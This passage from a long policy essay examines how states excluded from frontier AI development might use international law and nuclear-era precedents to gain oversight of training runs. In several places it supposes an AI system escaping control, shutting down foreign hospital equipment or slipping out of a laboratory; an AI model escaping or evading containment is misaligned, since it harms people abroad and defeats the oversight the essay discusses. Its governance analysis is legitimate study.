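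The most detailed account of what a government must do is the *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a group of lawyers whom the General Assembly elects to write down and develop international law. Pemmaraju (2023), who was the Commission's special rapporteur on the subject, recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the General Assembly only "took note" of the articles. The United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* listed no treaty based on them in 2015, and states have not concluded one since. Because the articles are not a treaty, they bind a state only where they match customary law, the rules that states follow because they believe they must. Some of the articles do, and the Court quoted the Commission's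 commentary in its climate opinion.

If the United States applied the articles to a large training run in Tennessee, it would first have to decide whether the run fell within their scope. The articles cover lawful activities that carry a risk of significant harm to people, property or the environment in another state, whether or not the two states share a border. The risk can be either a high probability of significant harm or a low probability of disastrous harm. The articles set no minimum probability, so a 1% chance of mass death would easily qualify, and the superforecasters' 0.38% probably would too. However, the commentary requires a danger that a properly informed observer would recognise.

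The government must then require operators to get its authorisation before starting the activity or making any major change to it, and must extend this requirement to activities already under way. If an operator breaks the conditions, the government must act, and if necessary withdraw the authorisation. The US government does not require a licence to train a frontier model. China requires companies to register AI services before offering them to the public, but this happens after training.

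The government must base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad. Customary law also requires such assessments, though the Court lets each state decide what they contain. AI companies already publish safety reports, and a government could perhaps adopt one as its own assessment. But these reports usually appear when a model is released, and the articles require the assessment before the government approves the activity.

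If the assessment reveals a risk of significant harm, the government must notify the states likely to be affected and send them the technical information on which the assessment is based. For a risk of extinction, that means notifying every other state. The government must then wait up to six months for their replies before deciding whether to authorize the activity. It may withhold data that is vital to its national security or that would reveal industrial secrets, though it must still share as much as it can. The design and abilities of a frontier model could easily fall under both exceptions, so the other states might receive little information.

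A state that has not been notified of an activity can request notification if it gives documented reasons. The state where the activity takes place must then either comply or explain in writing why it need not, and if the explanation doesn't satisfy the requesting state, the two must hold talks. During the talks, the state where the activity takes place must, on request, arrange feasible measures to reduce the risk and, "where appropriate", suspend the activity for a reasonable time, which is the closest the articles come to letting an excluded state pause it.

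The last step is consultation, which any of the states concerned can insist on. Together they must look for preventive measures that balance their interests fairly. The articles list factors to weigh, including the size of the risk, the value of the activity to the state that hosts it, the cost of prevention and whether there are safer alternatives. The talks are therefore mostly about how to carry out the activity safely rather than whether to carry it out.

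If consultations with the exposed states fail, the host state must take their interests into account, but it makes the final decision and may go ahead. The International Law Commission explained in its commentary that it meant to deny the exposed states a veto. In Pulp Mills, the Court likewise held that Uruguay should not have started building during the negotiation period, but was free to build once that period had ended without agreement.

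The articles entitle excluded states to information and a hearing but not to inspect a laboratory, which is slightly less than oversight. This would still be more than they have now. Peru's government, for example, currently learns about a new American model when the company announces it publicly.

### Is a training run a physical hazard?

The articles apply only to harm that an activity causes "through [its] physical consequences". The Commission added this condition mainly to exclude economic harm, such as the damage that one country's interest rates do to another. A data centre has physical consequences, including heat, noise and heavy electricity use, but these are not what people fear from frontier AI.

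According to the commentary, a stockpile of weapons falls within the articles because it may explode by accident, but not because an army may use the weapons in a war. By analogy, the articles fit loss of control better than misuse. An AI system that escapes and shuts down a foreign hospital's equipment resembles the accidental explosion. A terrorist's use of a published model to design a pathogen resembles the army's use of the weapons, since the harm depends on another person's decision.

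A permitted state could reply that the Commission wanted the harm to flow from physical properties like those of explosives, which software lacks. An excluded state could answer that software can still cause physical harm, such as the death of a patient whose ventilator stops. No court has decided the point, but the permitted state's argument seems plausible enough to give a reluctant judge a reason to exclude AI from the rules.

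If so, the general no-harm rule might still apply, because the principle in the Corfu Channel judgment isn't limited to fumes or explosives. Governments have cautiously extended its reasoning to computers. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts by computer. But they called this a voluntary norm, and it would not obviously cover a company that tries to prevent an AI's escape and fails.

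### A duty to regulate, from the right to life

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, avoid the problem of physical harm by starting from human rights. The three law professors, who teach in Hong Kong, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because of the danger of extinction. Their argument has five steps:

1. AI may cause human extinction, and although experts disagree about the probability, it is not zero.
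2. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm, and this principle is part of general international law.
3. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats to their lives as well as not to kill them arbitrarily.
4. This duty of protection extends to grave threats that are still uncertain.
5. States must therefore assess the danger from AI and pass and enforce laws to control its development.

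The second step is disputable because the precautionary principle comes from environmental law. Druzin and colleagues point out that states have also applied it to chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. They acknowledge that some lawyers still confine it to the environment, and that the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body found in 1998 that the principle had no authoritative formulation outside that field. The 2025 climate opinion strengthens the principle by making it a guide to due diligence, but it also concerned the environment.

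Critics such as John McGinnis, an American law professor, object that precaution would sacrifice AI's certain benefits to prevent a speculative harm. Druzin and colleagues reply that even Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, accepts it for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. This reply works against an objection about lost profits, but it is less convincing against Bostrom's argument that delay would cause deaths. A death that a cure would have prevented is also irreversible, so precaution seems to count against delaying AI as well as against developing it.

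The fourth step raises the problem of proof. Druzin and colleagues rely partly on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights about dangerous activities near people's homes. In one, methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people, after experts had warned the authorities of that risk. The judges knew that rubbish tips can explode, whereas no AI system has ever come close to causing human extinction. Druzin and colleagues also cite a complaint against Australia by people from low-lying islands in the Torres Strait. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, considered threats 10 to 15 years away. It did not find that Australia had violated the right to life, but it upheld the complaint under other rights.

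The best authority for excluded states is probably the Human Rights Committee's 2019 general comment on the right to life. It covers reasonably foreseeable threats, and it says a state can violate the right even if nobody dies, which is essential for an excluded state that fears extinction. However, the Committee expressly endorses precaution only when discussing the environment and climate change.

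It would be easier to prove a breach if developers had to show that their systems were safe. Druzin and colleagues consider this logical because developers hold most of the information, and there are precedents. Under a 1992 treaty on the north-east Atlantic, states that wanted to keep the option of dumping radioactive waste at sea had to report studies showing that it would be harmless. But they concede that a general reversal of the burden of proof lacks support, and the International Court of Justice refused to derive one from the precautionary approach in the Pulp Mills case. An excluded state would therefore have to prove a danger with evidence held largely on the servers of companies it has no right to inspect.

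Human rights treaties bind states, not private companies such as OpenAI, but this may be a less serious weakness than it seems. Druzin and colleagues rely on the state's duty to control private actors, and the International Court of Justice took the same view of companies that emit greenhouse gases. The state is responsible for its own failure to regulate private companies.

So a disaster caused by an American company would not automatically put the United States in breach. A claimant would have to show that the federal government could reasonably have done more. It could cite President Trump's revocation of his predecessor's order on AI safety, and the California governor's veto of a 2024 bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. The United States could answer that California passed a narrower law a year later, and that choosing light regulation is different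 from neglect. The tests that AISI ran are a simpler case, because AISI is part of the British government and its acts count as Britain's own.

The argument is weakest on whether a state's right-to-life obligations extend to people abroad, which Druzin and colleagues treat as a preliminary point. They cite a 2017 opinion in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that states can be responsible when activities on their territory harm people elsewhere. But the main UN treaty on this right protects individuals within a state's "territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The International Court of Justice accepts that jurisdiction can extend abroad, but declined in 2025 to decide when it does. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights dismissed a complaint by young Portuguese people about the emissions of 32 other countries, largely because those countries had no jurisdiction over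 them.

The professors count it as an advantage of human rights law that its courts and committees already exist. But neither of the two permitted states, China and the United States, has accepted the ones that matter here. China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights but never ratified it. The United States ratified it, but has long denied that it applies abroad and does not allow individuals to complain to the UN Human Rights Committee. It has also never accepted the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. Someone in Peru therefore could not bring a case against either state before these bodies. France or Britain would be easier to hold to the duty, but they matter much less to the risk.

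Even if all five steps succeed, they establish only a duty to regulate, and Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to others. A permitted state that licensed its laboratories and tested their models might satisfy the duty while continuing to build, and it would not have to give anyone in Lima a say in the decision.

### Suing a permitted state

A state with no say in AI development that wanted to sue would need a court with the power to hear the case. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both sides have consented, by a special agreement, in a treaty or through a general declaration. The United States withdrew its general declaration in the 1980s, while Nicaragua was suing it over US support for armed rebels. The People's Republic of China has never made one. The tribunal in the Trail case could rule against Canada only because Canada had agreed to arbitration,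 and neither the United States nor China has an obvious reason to do the same over AI.

Standing, the right to bring a claim, would be less of a problem. The International Court of Justice held in its climate opinion that states owe the international community as a whole a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, because all states share an interest in the atmosphere and the high seas. Any state may therefore complain of a breach, even if it has not been specially injured. AI isn't a shared resource like these, but a risk of extinction threatens each state directly, so Bolivia could argue that the United States owes the duty to Bolivia itself. A state that has not been injured can normally demand only that the breach stop, not compensation for itself, but stopping the breach is what an excluded state would want.

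Bringing a claim before any damage occurs is harder. In 2007 the Court held that a state breaks its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. If the same rule applied to human extinction, no state would be left to bring a claim. The climate opinion is more helpful, because the Court stated that the duty of prevention can arise before any harm and that a state can be responsible "whether the act causes harm or not". Damage and its causes matter only when the claimant seeks reparation.

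The safest claim for an excluded state would be about procedure. In 2015 the International Court of Justice found that Costa Rica had broken international law by building a road along its border river without first assessing the risk to Nicaragua, although Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. An excluded state could similarly claim that the United States had let a training run begin without any risk assessment. It would have to show a risk of significant harm, but not that the system would probably cause a catastrophe.

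A state that sued over dangerous AI development at the International Court of Justice might win very little. When Argentina sued Uruguay and Nicaragua sued Costa Rica, the Court's remedy for breaches of procedural duties was a declaration that the breaches had occurred. The Court can order a state to stop an activity while a case is pending, but in 2006 it refused to halt construction of pulp mills in Uruguay because Argentina had not shown an imminent threat of irreparable damage. If the losing state ignored a final judgment, the winner could turn to the Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto enforcement measures.

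### Asking for an opinion

An advisory opinion avoids the problem of consent. The General Assembly can ask the International Court of Justice a legal question by a vote that no single state can veto, and excluded states hold nearly all the votes. The climate opinion began with a request that Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, put forward with the support of 17 other countries and the Assembly adopted by consensus in March 2023, according to UN News' *General Assembly votes to seek World Court's opinion* (2023). It was only the Court's fifth unanimous advisory opinion, according to the American Society of International Law.

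An advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice could settle several open questions about AI. The UN General Assembly could ask the Court whether the no-harm rule covers training AI systems, whether a state must assess the danger and notify other states beforehand, and whether the right to life protects people abroad. National judges could rely on the answers, and governments with no say in AI development could cite them in negotiations.

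An advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice would not be binding, and the Court would probably avoid judging any particular state, as it did in its opinion on climate change. Because scientists do not agree on how dangerous AI is, the Court might say only that states must take reasonable care if a serious risk exists, which the states where AI is being developed could accept without changing anything.

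The follow-up to the climate opinion gives some idea of the likely response. In May 2026 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the opinion that, like the opinion itself, was non-binding. IISD's *UN initiates follow up to ICJ opinion on climate change* (2026) reports that one delegate told the Assembly the Court had overreached into state sovereignty and was interfering with each state's right to run its own energy policy. The United States or China could easily say the same about AI policy.

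The process is also slow. Almost 28 months passed between the Assembly's request and the Court's opinion. If the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputer kept doubling every year, it would grow about fivefold in that time. The excluded states might also dislike parts of the answer, since duties to license and assess AI would also apply to France, India and any other country that later wanted to build its own.

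No government appears to have asked the General Assembly to request an advisory opinion on AI from the International Court of Justice, though academics or campaigners may well have suggested it. Vanuatu's request for an opinion on climate change began as a campaign by Pacific law students in 2019, four years before the General Assembly vote, so a proposal on AI could be at a similar stage without having reached a diplomat.

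## What exposed states obtained in earlier cases

Governments have tried before to stop other governments from creating a danger, most often with nuclear weapons. They used speeches, lawsuits, UN votes and treaties, with very different results.

### Fallout from Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, a Pacific territory it governed under UN supervision. The designers of the test, code-named Castle Bravo, had expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tonnes of TNT, but it was equal to 15 million. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited atolls, and the US Navy took two or three days to evacuate the people there. Ash also fell on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat outside the danger zone the Americans had declared. All 23 crew members became ill, and the radio operator died in September.

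In April 1954, Marshallese leaders petitioned the UN for an immediate end to US nuclear tests in their islands or, if that was impossible, for better precautions. The UN's Trusteeship Council recommended precautions, and the United States kept testing there until 1958. In 1955, the United States paid Japan $2 million for damage from the tests, without admitting liability.

On 2 April 1954, Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru made four proposals about hydrogen bomb tests in a speech to India's House of the People (*Parliamentary Debates*, 1954). He wanted the powers testing the bombs to agree to a "standstill" on explosions, even if ending production took longer. He asked them and the UN to publish the weapons' known effects and indicate the probable ones. He also called for a UN subcommittee of the powers most involved to start private talks on the standstill immediately. Finally, he wanted states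 that did not make the weapons to press for all this, because the tests already affected them. Nehru didn't claim to know how dangerous the tests were, and he argued partly from the fact that even scientists could not establish their full effects.

The superpowers largely ignored Nehru's call to halt nuclear testing, according to The Wire's *Homi Bhabha, Jawaharlal Nehru and the Bomb*. A US government committee discussed the proposal and agreed unanimously that the country should give up testing only in return for something of equal value. China was more receptive. In the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation between Deputy [Foreign] Minister Zhang Hanfu and Indian Ambassador* (1954), the ambassador recalls Premier Zhou Enlai telling him that China "more or less" agreed with India. China had no bomb at the time, and it began atmospheric tests ten years later.

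Exposed states obtained a source of information in December 1955, when the General Assembly created the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, with members from 15 countries. India, Japan, Mexico and Egypt had seats alongside the three states that then had the bomb. The committee could collect and assess measurements that governments sent it, but it could not inspect test sites or order a halt to testing. The United States and Britain supported it partly because a scientific study was an easier answer to public alarm than a test ban. Its 1958 report nevertheless stated that an end to contamination from nuclear explosions would benefit human health, which made it harder for the testing states to call the fallout harmless.

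The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States soon followed. More nuclear tests took place in 1962 than in any other year. By then researchers had found radioactive strontium from fallout in milk and in the baby teeth of American children. Talks on a complete ban failed over how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow on its territory. In August 1963 the three governments settled for the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It permits underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crosses a border. More than 100 other states signed it, but France and China refused.

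The treaty protected people from fallout. The UN radiation committee estimated that the average person's yearly dose from nuclear tests peaked at 0.11 millisieverts in 1963 and had fallen to about 0.005 by 2000. But the treaty hardly slowed the development of weapons. About 1,500 of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 were underground, most of them after 1963. Nehru had seen a halt to testing as a first step towards abolishing the weapons, but MP-IDSA's *Averting Armageddon* says even a comprehensive test ban was a "chimera" in the decades that followed.

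It is hard to say how much the exposed states contributed to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. India and Japan kept nuclear testing on the UN's agenda for nine years, but the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated the treaty among themselves in Moscow. Those three had their own reasons to agree: the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them, they hoped to make it harder for other countries to develop a bomb, and fallout had contaminated the milk their own citizens drank.

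### Australia and New Zealand against France

France continued testing nuclear weapons in the open air over French Polynesia, mainly at Mururoa, an atoll some 6,000 kilometres east of the Australian mainland. In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand each sued France at the International Court of Justice. The court's judgment in *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974) shows that Australia and France disagreed about the danger. Australia complained of fallout on its territory, and France replied that the amount was negligible and no threat to Australians' health.

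France denied that the Court had jurisdiction and never appeared. In June 1973 the Court ordered it to avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australia while the case was pending. France held another series of tests that July and August and one more the next summer. Australia called this "a clear and deliberate breach" but could not enforce the order. New Zealand sent a frigate to the test area with a cabinet minister on board, which attracted much publicity.

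In May 1973 a French minister told parliament that the government would not cancel or modify its nuclear tests, whatever other countries said. On 8 June 1974, less than two weeks after a new president took office, his staff announced that France would be ready to move to underground explosions after that summer's series. They gave the progress of the weapons programme as the reason and did not mention the protests. Australia's Attorney-General complained that the announcement fell well short of a promise.

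In the *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)*, the International Court of Justice found by nine votes to six that France had bound itself, through its statements, to hold no more atmospheric tests in the South Pacific. The Court concluded that Australia had achieved its aim and that there was nothing left to decide, so it never ruled on whether the tests had been lawful.

Australia got a binding commitment that it had failed to get through diplomacy, but later claimants got no precedent against imposing such a risk. A permitted state could bind itself over AI in the same way. If its president publicly promised never to allow a certain kind of training run, and meant the promise to be binding, other states might hold the country to it. A promise by OpenAI or Alibaba would not bind the company's home state, since only a state's own declarations bind it.

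France then tested underground at the same atolls, well over 100 times, until 1996. When New Zealand tried to revive its case in 1995, the Court refused by 12 votes to 3 because the original complaint had been about atmospheric tests. New Zealand's narrow demand had been easier for France to meet, but it left New Zealand with no claim against the underground tests.

The lawsuit probably had some influence. France withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in January 1974, which suggests the suit had annoyed it. But France also had another way to test. Australia's own record was a weakness too, because it had earlier approved and taken part in British and American atmospheric tests, as the American lawyer Bishop records in his digest of the judgment. An excluded state that had rented out land for a permitted state's data centres might expect a similar objection.

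### A promise to disarm

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, is the closest precedent for a two-tier regime that states have agreed to. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other members promise never to acquire the weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and the promise in Article VI. This article obliges the five to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament, according to a South African government statement, *International Relations and Cooporation participates in 11th Review Conference* (EIN Presswire, 2026). It sets no deadline and names nobody to judge whether the five are negotiating in good faith.

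The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons once had a way to press the five nuclear-weapon states for more. The treaty was to run for 25 years, after which its members had to choose between extending it indefinitely and extending it for fixed periods, as MP-IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026* recounts. Fixed periods would have let the members without weapons ask every few years what the five had done about disarmament under Article VI. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely in return for political commitments, including the completion of a full test ban treaty. A member can still withdraw, but few governments would find that threat attractive, because withdrawal would also free their neighbours to build bombs.

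In 2000 the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. The treaty's members have met every few years to review progress, but the 2015, 2022 and 2026 meetings all ended without agreement, and the next is not due until 2031, according to Global Issues' *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus* (2026). The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026. At the 2026 review, South Africa's delegate argued that modernising arsenals contradicted the commitment to good faith.

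The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty can point to a fall in the world's nuclear warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to little more than 12,000 now. Most of that reduction came from agreements between Washington and Moscow and from the end of the Cold War, and the total is likely to rise again. States without nuclear weapons did gain a lot from the treaty, because each is safer if its neighbours have no bomb. The treaty's limits on the spread of weapons also benefited the five, and they worked far better than Article VI, which commits parties to negotiate disarmament.

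### Taking disarmament to court

In 1994 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was ever lawful. In its 1996 advisory opinion, the Court concluded that it would generally violate the laws of war, but could not say whether this was true in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence", when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this conclusion, and the president's casting vote decided it. The Court did not rule that possessing nuclear weapons was illegal.

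In 1996 the judges of the International Court of Justice unanimously read Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as an obligation to complete negotiations on nuclear disarmament as well as to hold them. This went further than the nuclear powers had wanted, but in the 30 years since, they have not begun joint negotiations to abolish their arsenals. A clear opinion about AI could also go unheeded if the states permitted to develop it thought they would have to give up too much to comply.

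The United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands, and in 1986 it set up a $150 million fund to settle the resulting claims. A tribunal created under the settlement later awarded more than $2 billion, which the fund could not cover. In 2014 the Marshall Islands sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice for failing to meet their obligation to negotiate disarmament, and did not ask for money. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance, and the other six did not agree to be sued.

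The Court dismissed the three remaining cases in October 2016 without ruling on the merits. The majority held that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed its claims, because its earlier statements had not made the three states aware that it was accusing them of a breach. The judges split eight to eight in the British case and the president broke the tie, while the votes on India and Pakistan were nine to seven. Many lawyers thought the test too strict, since the accused states had shown in court that they disagreed with the claims. A government planning to sue over AI could easily avoid this problem by first sending the other state a letter that named the obligation and the breach. It could still sue only a state that had accepted the Court's jurisdiction.

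The Marshall Islands' separate suit against the United States in its own courts failed in 2017. The appeals court held that Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not create a duty that American courts could enforce, and that disarmament was a matter for the elected branches of government.

### A ban without the states that have the weapons

States that had lost patience with Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty wrote their own treaty. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which outlaws developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use them. It took effect in 2021. By its first review conference, in late 2026, it had 75 members and 26 further signatories, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026).

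No nuclear-armed state has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and none attended the members' meeting in March 2025 even as an observer, judging by the attendance list in the United Nations' *Draft report of the third Meeting of States Parties* (2025). New Zealand attended as a member. Australia, which relies on American nuclear protection, and the Marshall Islands attended only as observers. The treaty lets a nuclear-armed state join and then destroy its weapons under international verification, but it can't force one to do so.

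The treaty also requires members to care for victims of nuclear testing within their jurisdiction and to clean up contaminated land. Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union carried out more than 450 tests, has joined. The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Leads Global Push for Nuclear Disarmament in New York* (2025) reports that Kazakhstan hopes for an international trust fund to support this work. Because Russia has not joined, the duty to repair the damage falls on Kazakhstan.

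Members of the nuclear ban treaty (TPNW) increasingly argue from their own security as well as from compassion for victims. Their March 2025 declaration described nuclear weapons as a threat to "the existence of all states", including those that oppose the weapons, according to UNA-UK's *TPNW states reject nuclear deterrence as a legitimate security strategy*. Austria, as coordinator of the members' consultations, argued in the United Nations' *Report of the coordinator for the consultative process on security concerns* (2025) that other countries' continued reliance on the weapons directly and seriously threatens the members' security. South Africa's foreign minister, Lamola (2026), said in *2026 High-Level Segment of the Conference on Disarmament* that no state should claim a right to weapons that put humanity at such risk.

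Excluded states make much the same complaint about frontier AI as members of the nuclear ban treaty make about nuclear weapons. Nuclear-armed governments usually answer that deterrence prevents large wars, so their arsenals protect everyone. The states permitted to develop frontier AI could make a similar argument. South Africa's Xolisa Mabhongo, who presided over the treaty's 2026 conference, replied to the deterrence argument that the idea of keeping nuclear weapons forever without their ever being used "defies credibility". The treaty's 75 members have not persuaded any nuclear-armed state of this.

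Research on famine gives the members' claim some support. In *Global food insecurity and famine*, Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) modelled how smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war would block sunlight and reduce harvests. They estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than 5 billion people within two years. The two countries together have fewer than 500 million inhabitants, so most of the deaths would be in other countries. In the smallest war they studied, between India and Pakistan, about 255 million people would be without food.

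These figures assume that countries stop trading food, and they depend on how much smoke rises high enough to stay in the air for years. A team at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, found that far less smoke would rise that high in a war between India and Pakistan. Scientists can still test the parts of this estimate against volcanic eruptions, forest fires and crop records. An excluded state has no comparable model of how frontier AI would harm its people.

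### The collider lawsuits

Most of the nuclear cases began with harm that had already happened. The case of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator run by the European laboratory CERN under the French-Swiss border, is a better match for a danger that nobody has yet seen. Before it started in 2008, critics feared that its collisions might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth, or "strangelets", hypothetical particles that would turn ordinary matter into more strangelets. CERN then had 20 member states, all European. If the critics had been right, people in every other country would also have died, without having had a say in whether to run the collider.

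Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in a federal court in Hawaii to stop American participation in the Large Hadron Collider until the government had assessed the danger more fully. The judge dismissed the case in September 2008 because the American contribution of $531 million was too small a part of the project for the environmental law they relied on to apply. In 2010 the appeal court added that a speculative fear of future harm did not entitle Wagner to sue, and that an order against the US government could not have stopped a machine it did not control.

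European courts also rejected such challenges. The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency order in August 2008. In 2010 Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a complaint from a woman who wanted her government to intervene at CERN. The court held that she had to give a coherent account of how the experiments could cause the damage she feared, however great that damage might be.

CERN had a strong scientific defence. Cosmic rays have struck the Earth and other bodies in space for billions of years, often with more energy than the collider produces, and the Earth and dense stars have survived. The philosopher Toby Ord and two colleagues pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that such a safety argument might contain a mistake. If a calculation puts the risk at one in a billion but has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of a flaw matters more. The legal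 scholar Eric Johnson suggested in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) that judges who cannot follow the physics could still examine who wrote the safety report and what they stood to gain from it.

Courts could use Johnson's approach for AI, where the developers also write most of the safety reports. Excluded states would have a stronger scientific case than the collider's opponents did. Cosmic rays have produced similar collisions to the collider's for billions of years, but frontier AI has no such natural precedent. Many AI researchers also take the chance of extinction seriously, whereas hardly any physicist thought the collider dangerous. But a court in Peru would have as little control over a data centre in Tennessee as the court in Hawaii had over CERN.

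### What each remedy produced

The results look quite different when they are sorted by remedy.

| Remedy | What exposed states or people obtained | What they failed to obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Information and a hearing | Seats on the UN radiation committee, from 1955 | Inspection of test sites |
| Compensation | $2 million for Japan; a $150 million fund for the Marshall Islands | Most of the $2 billion that the islands' tribunal awarded |
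| Veto | Nothing | A power to block any test or weapon |
| End to one method | The 1963 ban on atmospheric tests; France's promise of 1974 | An end to underground tests at that time |
| End to the whole activity | A duty to negotiate, and a ban that binds only its members | Nuclear disarmament; a halt to the collider |

Japan's compensation and the UN radiation committee came first, both within two years of Castle Bravo, but neither required the testing states to stop anything. The closest thing to a veto was the International Court of Justice's interim order of 1973, which France ignored. Exposed states never obtained a binding halt on nuclear weapons, though they did obtain one on atmospheric testing, the kind that harmed outsiders most directly.

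### Visible harm and a substitute

One explanation of this pattern is that exposed states succeed when the harm is visible and the builder has another way to get what it wants. Atmospheric testing met both conditions, because anyone with a Geiger counter could detect fallout and bomb designers could learn much the same from underground tests. Nuclear arsenals met only the first. Hiroshima had shown the harm, but governments that rely on deterrence know of no substitute for the bomb. The collider met neither condition, because its critics could point to no harm and no other machine could do the same experiments.

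The availability of underground testing did not end the fallout by itself. The United States held its first fully contained underground test in 1957, six years before the Partial Test Ban Treaty, but still carried out dozens of atmospheric tests in 1962. France is the stronger example. It tested underground in the Algerian Sahara from 1961, then moved to Polynesia in 1966 and tested in the open air for eight years. It could have kept testing underground, but that was less convenient for the larger weapons it wanted to develop. Exposed states may have mattered most by making atmospheric testing politically harder to continue, though France's new president and the progress of its programme could also explain why it stopped.

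If the explanation is roughly right, excluded states have a good chance of changing how developers test AI systems for hacking ability. The victims in the 2026 incidents were identifiable, and developers could run similar exercises on networks with no route to the internet. Excluded states would find it much harder to stop frontier training. The powerful but limited AI tools that Aguirre proposes would provide many of the same benefits, but they would probably not satisfy a government that wants superintelligence to stay ahead of a rival.

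The test ban also shows how a lesser measure can weaken pressure for a stronger one. Once the fallout stopped, the campaign against testing lost much of its support, while the nuclear powers kept improving their weapons. A permitted state could similarly answer complaints by keeping its most capable models inside the laboratory. That would reduce misuse by outsiders, but a model could still escape, and other governments would know less about the risk.

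Too few cases exist to establish the explanation. The nuclear cases involved the same weapons, many of the same governments and often the same court, so they are closer to one long dispute than to several independent cases. None of them involved an activity with a substitute but no visible harm, so they can't show whether visible harm was necessary. A different selection of cases could also change the conclusion. Including chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, for instance, would add a success in which the main producers led the way to a ban.

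These cases also cannot show how exposed states would fare against a danger that gives no warning. The Marshallese could petition the UN in April 1954 because most of them had survived the US nuclear tests that March. France's Pacific neighbours had years of measurements to put before a court, and each new series of tests gave them another chance to protest. An AI catastrophe might follow many minor incidents, giving excluded states similar opportunities, or it might be the first harm that anyone outside the laboratory noticed.

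## Oversight by states that do not build frontier AI

Oversight of frontier AI would be a modest start, because it leaves decisions about development with the builder. Japan and India had a similarly modest start on nuclear testing, with seats on the UN's radiation committee nearly eight years before there was a test ban. Oversight has five parts, and a state could have any of them without the others: notice of large training runs, incident reports, access for independent evaluators, inspection, and a meeting of states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

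### Notice, evaluation and a meeting

Only the developer knows that it is about to start a large training run, so it would have to tell its own government, which would then notify others. A useful notice would give the location, the planned computing power, the abilities the developer expects the model to have and the precautions it will take. The International Law Commission's articles on hazardous activities already describe a similar kind of notice, but they let a state withhold industrial secrets and data vital to its security. Developers have a legitimate reason to want that exception, because a notice that shows where a company is training its most valuable model also helps anyone who wants to steal it. A vaguer notice would be safer but less useful, since Peru's government, for example, could do little if it learned only that a large training run will start in Tennessee next month.

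Notice of large training runs also does not cover progress made without one. A developer can make a finished model more capable by giving it better tools or more time to work on each problem.

Independent evaluators could catch such changes because they test the model itself. They need enough time, some account of how the developer trained the model, and a working copy, preferably without the filters that block dangerous requests. Unless a law requires more, the developer decides how much of this to provide, and outside testers have sometimes had only days with a new model.

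Most excluded states would have no evaluators to send. An opinion article in The Jakarta Post points out that Southeast Asia is about to run banks, logistics and public services on American and Chinese models, although its countries differ starkly in their ability to evaluate them. A government without evaluators has to rely on outside ones, perhaps at a British or American institute that has promised the developer confidentiality, and may see only a summary of the results. Governments that can't each afford a team of evaluators might be able to fund one together, and ASEAN, the regional bloc, would be an obvious host. The team would need to contain its tests better than AISI did in July 2026.

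States could agree to meet whenever a model crosses a capability threshold, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen. Whoever finds that a model can do this would have to report it, and all states could then attend a meeting within 30 days. The finding would usually have to come from the developer, which could expect delay and bad publicity for reporting it. It would also come only after the model existed, when the company's staff might already be using it and thieves could steal it. Governments at the meeting could ask hard questions, but a right of oversight would not let them block the release.

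### An AI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

Incident reports should go from the developer to whoever the incident affected. A case in Australia shows what happens when no law requires them.

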